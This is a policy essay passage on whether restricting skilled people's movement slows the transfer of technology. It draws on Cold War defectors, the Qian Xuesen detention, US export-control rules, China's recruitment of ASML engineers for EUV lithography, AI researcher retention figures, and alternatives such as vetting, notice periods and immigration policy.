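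Soviet officials also wasted some of what they had gained. Party leaders wouldn't let a foreigner run Zelenograd, and Sarant lost his post there within months of Khrushchev's fall in October 1964. Leningrad officials attacked him for hiring on merit, which often meant hiring Jews and people outside the party. In the 1980s the Soviet chip industry was still years behind.

Apart from Barr and one other engineer, Kuchment found almost no scientists or engineers who had defected to work on Soviet weapons. A travel ban on all American electrical engineers would have restricted the whole profession to stop these two. If Western Electric had phoned the Signal Corps, it would not have hired Barr.

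### The rocket scientist Washington detained

Qian Xuesen went from China to the United States in 1935, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He applied for citizenship in 1949, but officials refused and treated him as a security threat, partly because his name appeared on a Communist Party document from 1938. According to Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, he then spent five years under house arrest and surveillance. He could teach but not do classified research.

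Qian Xuesen was one of about 150 Chinese whom the immigration service barred from leaving the United States during the Korean War because their skills might help Beijing. By June 1954 the Defense Department had informally reviewed the cases and found that Qian was the only one it couldn't let go, according to the U.S. State Department's telegram *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation*. The telegram also says he no longer wanted to leave. Washington revoked his order, the last still in force, on 3 August 1955, according to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva*. Caltech says this was in exchange for American pilots captured in Korea.

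Qian went on to lead China's missile programme. In 1966 a Dongfeng-2 missile from the institute he had built up carried a nuclear warhead to its target in the Xinjiang desert. Dan Kimball, who as the US Navy's under-secretary had tried to keep him in the country, called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Kimball also reportedly said that Qian was worth five divisions (*Missile pioneer left his mark on both sides of the Pacific*, South China Morning Post).

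A 1960s book, quoted in UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons war* (2024), claimed that without American help China wouldn't have had nuclear weapons and rockets until the late 1970s. That implies the help saved China at least ten years, which probably greatly overstates Qian's contribution. Soviet advisers and sample missiles reached China in the late 1950s, and China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. Qian had also been away from classified American work for five years.

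Day reports in *A dragon in winter* that Qian's biographer, Iris Chang, said the biggest gaps in her knowledge of him concerned his role in the Chinese programmes. American officials seem to have filled such gaps with guesses. A 1998 US intelligence briefing said that Qian had taken Titan missile technology to China. Aftergood (2008) points out in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret* that the first Titan contract dates from October 1955, after Qian had left the United States.

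Detaining Qian gained the United States little. It kept him out of China for five years, but Beijing didn't start a missile programme until 1956, so China may not have had much use for him earlier. Meanwhile the United States lost his weapons research, and then he left for China.

Most of the others Washington detained chose to stay. By the end of 1955 only 39 of the 150 had left, according to the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy's *Chinese Students in the United States, 1948-55* (1956). That count stops only months after the last orders ended, and China's negotiator complained that many were afraid to apply because the FBI questioned applicants (U.S. State Department, *Telegram 354 from Geneva*). But the committee's wider figures also suggest that most chose to stay. The State Department spent about $8 million, or some $2,200 each, supporting Chinese students and scholars cut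 off from home by the civil war. By 1956 more than 600 Chinese who had come as students or scholars were teaching at American universities.

### What US law can reach

Under the deemed export rule, an employer needs a licence to show a technology to a Chinese engineer in the United States if sending that technology to China would require one. When Hardy (2004) wrote *Export Controls and Universities*, the rules still counted it as an export if someone gained experience in the United States and then used it abroad. The current definition does not include this.

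The rule has wide exceptions. It doesn't apply to permanent residents, and the general exemptions for university courses and fundamental research also apply. The research exemption follows a 1985 presidential directive, which says the government should classify federally funded university research that it wants to protect. Hardy also describes a dispute over the definition of technology for the "use" of equipment, which covered operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. In 2004 the Commerce Department considered changing "and" to "or", which might have required a licence to teach a foreign student merely to operate a controlled instrument. It dropped the idea two years later.

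BIS was also cautious in October 2022, when it left deemed exports out of its new licence requirements for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Those requirements therefore added no restrictions on Chinese engineers designing such chips in California.

The same package did restrict Americans who help Chinese factories. A "US person" needs a licence to support a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, even if nothing in the plant is American. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States. Equipment makers pulled staff out of Chinese plants within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

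A green card changes which of the two rules applies to a Chinese engineer. Before she gets one, her employer may need a licence to teach her. Afterwards her employer can teach her freely, but she needs a licence to help an advanced Chinese chip plant. The US-persons rule can therefore cover know-how that exists only in a person's head, which few other controls can do. Like Britain's old threat to seize the property of emigrant artisans, it works mainly on people who have something to lose in the country they leave. An engineer can give up her green card, and the rule doesn't bind a Dutch engineer who has never had one.

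Visa screening takes place before the person arrives. In 1981 the Reagan administration set up a committee to examine visa applications from Soviet scientists, and it delayed or denied visas for conferences on fusion, robotics and cryptography, according to Brookings. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Officials can apply this test quickly, but a student's university is a poor predictor of what that student will do ten years later.

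Prosecutors usually act only after know-how has been taken. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. While preparing to run a start-up in China, he had copied material on Google's AI chips, and on the software that makes thousands of them work together, into notes on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Those files gave prosecutors evidence they would not have had if he had memorized the designs instead.

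Even a clear court victory may not help a company much once a skilled employee has left. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer it accused of taking its secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with government support, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

### ASML's former engineers

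The same Reuters investigation contains the best evidence that recruits are transferring know-how that Washington has tried hard to contain. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers reportedly completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. The machine produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

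China began aggressively recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff were prime targets because they knew a great deal and had fewer obligations to their old employer. One recruit received a false identity card with his bonus, then recognised former colleagues at his new workplace who were also using false names. China also recruited Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose group in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Two ASML employees still in the Netherlands said that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

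Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that reverse engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. But the team also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took parts apart and reassembled them while a camera filmed each desk. As with the Finns in Karelia, it's hard to say how much credit belongs to the people and how much to the tools.

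The project's prototype lags mainly because the team can't get mirrors like those of Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML. ASML's engineers know how to combine the parts of an EUV machine, but much of the skill needed to make the parts belongs to the staff of other firms, so hiring from ASML doesn't bring in the whole process. Huawei seems to have understood this, since the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its recruiters had offered Zeiss employees up to three times their salaries.

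News since then suggests slow progress on EUV and faster progress on older machines:

| Date | Report | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) | A Shanghai company has begun mass production of the older type of machine, for delivery in 2026 |
| August 2026 | James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* | Production of the older type is about five machines a year, against ASML's 130, and the EUV prototype still has made no chips |
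| October 2026 | Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* | A start-up, Langdao Silex, has shown an EUV light source that is three to five years from mass production |

The start-up's 15 watts is about a seventeenth of the 250 watts that ASML needed for volume production. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade, and suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and persuade Washington to lift its restrictions. This is some evidence against the insiders' date of 2030, but it isn't decisive, because Langdao Silex's light source may not be the one in Shenzhen. The insiders are also forecasting working chips from a prototype, while the experts are forecasting a machine that a factory could use.

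ASML took 18 years to go from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China took ten years, counting from 2025, it would reach that point in 2035. The recruited engineers might deserve much of the credit for the eight years saved, but so would the fact that everyone now knows EUV works. The controls would still have kept EUV machines out of Chinese factories for about 16 years after others had them.

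Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes a China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. It's unclear what the authorities could lawfully have done about retired engineers. ASML told Reuters that it can't restrict where former employees work, and European privacy law limits its ability even to track them. The Dutch government is preparing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff who handle sensitive technology.

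The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had a Taiwanese founder, and a researcher quoted by Freethink attributes much of its success to hiring engineers from Taiwan. The US-persons rule does not cover Dutch or Taiwanese engineers, so Washington depends on other governments to stop know-how from spreading through such hiring.

### Who stays and who goes home

Unlike in lithography, a large share of the best researchers in AI come from China. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference and classed roughly the top fifth as top-tier. The share of this top tier with first degrees from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022. Among those working at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had first degrees from China and 37 percent from the United States. A ban on Chinese researchers would therefore remove the largest group of top researchers in American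 AI.

Most top-tier Chinese researchers at American institutions seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced 100 who were there in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. The sample leaves out people who went home straight after graduate school, so the share of all Chinese students who stay is lower.

Suppose the United States admits 100 Chinese researchers, 87 of them stay, and each would produce one unit of work a year without American training. If the United States had refused them all, China would have had 100 units. Instead, the United States gains the work of 87 researchers and China has only the 13 who return. American training would have to make those 13 nearly eight times as productive (100/13 = 7.7) before China gained from the arrangement. If only half stayed, training would have to make the returners only twice as productive, which a few years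 at a leading laboratory might well do. The case for openness therefore depends heavily on the share who stay.

That calculation assumes that everyone the United States refuses would work in China, but some would go to Britain or Canada. It also uses averages, which are a poor guide to theft because one person with access to a model's weights could do more harm than hundreds of ordinary departures. Restricting who can copy the weights is a much less burdensome precaution than excluding the other researchers.

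A ban on students would have done little to hold back DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company. Researchers at the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, mostly for a single year. DeepSeek's researchers learned a great deal from American research, but largely by reading published work, much as Sarant did in Leningrad.

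MacroPolo's figures also suggest that American institutions are losing some of their appeal to top researchers. The share of top-tier researchers who worked in the United States fell from 59 percent to 42 percent in the same three years, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. Papers are an incomplete measure because the leading American companies publish less than they used to, but that does not easily explain such a large change.

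### China restricts its own experts

Beijing has also started to worry about skilled people taking know-how abroad. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Reuters reported that staff on Huawei's chip teams often sleep on site during the working week, and that those with sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones.

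These limits probably protect some secrets, but they also slow learning. Few Huawei employees know what other teams are doing. Western Electric, where Barr worked, by contrast encouraged its manufacturing engineers to study weapons they weren't assigned to, because experience on one project often helped with another. That openness also helped spies inside the company.

The limits could also put off some of the people China wants back, since a Chinese researcher who goes home from California may not be able to leave again. China has tried to reduce that worry for some recruits. Reuters reports that China gave Chinese passports to some naturalised citizens of other countries and let them keep their foreign ones, although Chinese law forbids dual citizenship.

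### Alternatives to a ban

A company can vet the people it trusts with its most sensitive work. Gekker and colleagues list personnel vetting adapted to AI among their priorities, although their experts didn't rank it among the ten most important. Vetting costs less than excluding a nationality. It might catch someone like Barr, whose record was available to anyone who asked, but it wouldn't catch an ASML engineer who worked honestly for 30 years, retired and then received an offer.

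A company can also make its staff wait before they join a competitor, through a non-compete clause or a long notice period on full pay. The wait is more useful when the know-how goes out of date quickly. If an AI company expects its rivals to work out a training method within nine months, a six-month wait uses up two-thirds of the advantage before the researcher can share it. If an engineer's knowledge of lithography would save a rival ten years, the same wait uses up only 5 percent. So waiting periods suit AI companies much better than equipment makers.

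California, where most of the leading American AI companies are, doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, and many people credit that rule with the rapid spread of ideas in Silicon Valley. Long paid notice periods are therefore a more realistic option there. Non-competes can also backfire. The economists Matt Marx, Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming found that after Michigan's courts began enforcing them in the 1980s, inventors there became more likely to move to states that didn't. Similarly, a Dutch engineer who can't take another job in Europe may find an offer from Shenzhen more attractive, because Dutch courts have little power there.

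Higher pay directly reduces the incentive to leave. Paying 300 retired specialists $100,000 a year for five years to advise the company and take no competing work would cost $150 million, about 60 percent of the price of one EUV machine. Much of that money would go to people who were never going to leave, and some specialists would still leave for family, patriotism or the chance to lead a project. Barr and Sarant left out of conviction and to avoid arrest, and no salary would have kept them. But the size of China's signing bonuses suggests that money matters to many recruits, and $150 million is a small sum for a company with such a valuable monopoly.

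Easier immigration influences the largest group, the students and researchers who haven't yet decided where to live. A quick, reliable route to a green card gives them a reason to settle, and makes them subject to the US-persons rule if they later want to help a Chinese chip plant. American policy has often gone the other way. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, the usual first step for skilled foreigners who want to work in the United States. A company may pay that for a famous researcher, but it will hesitate to do so for a promising 26-year-old.
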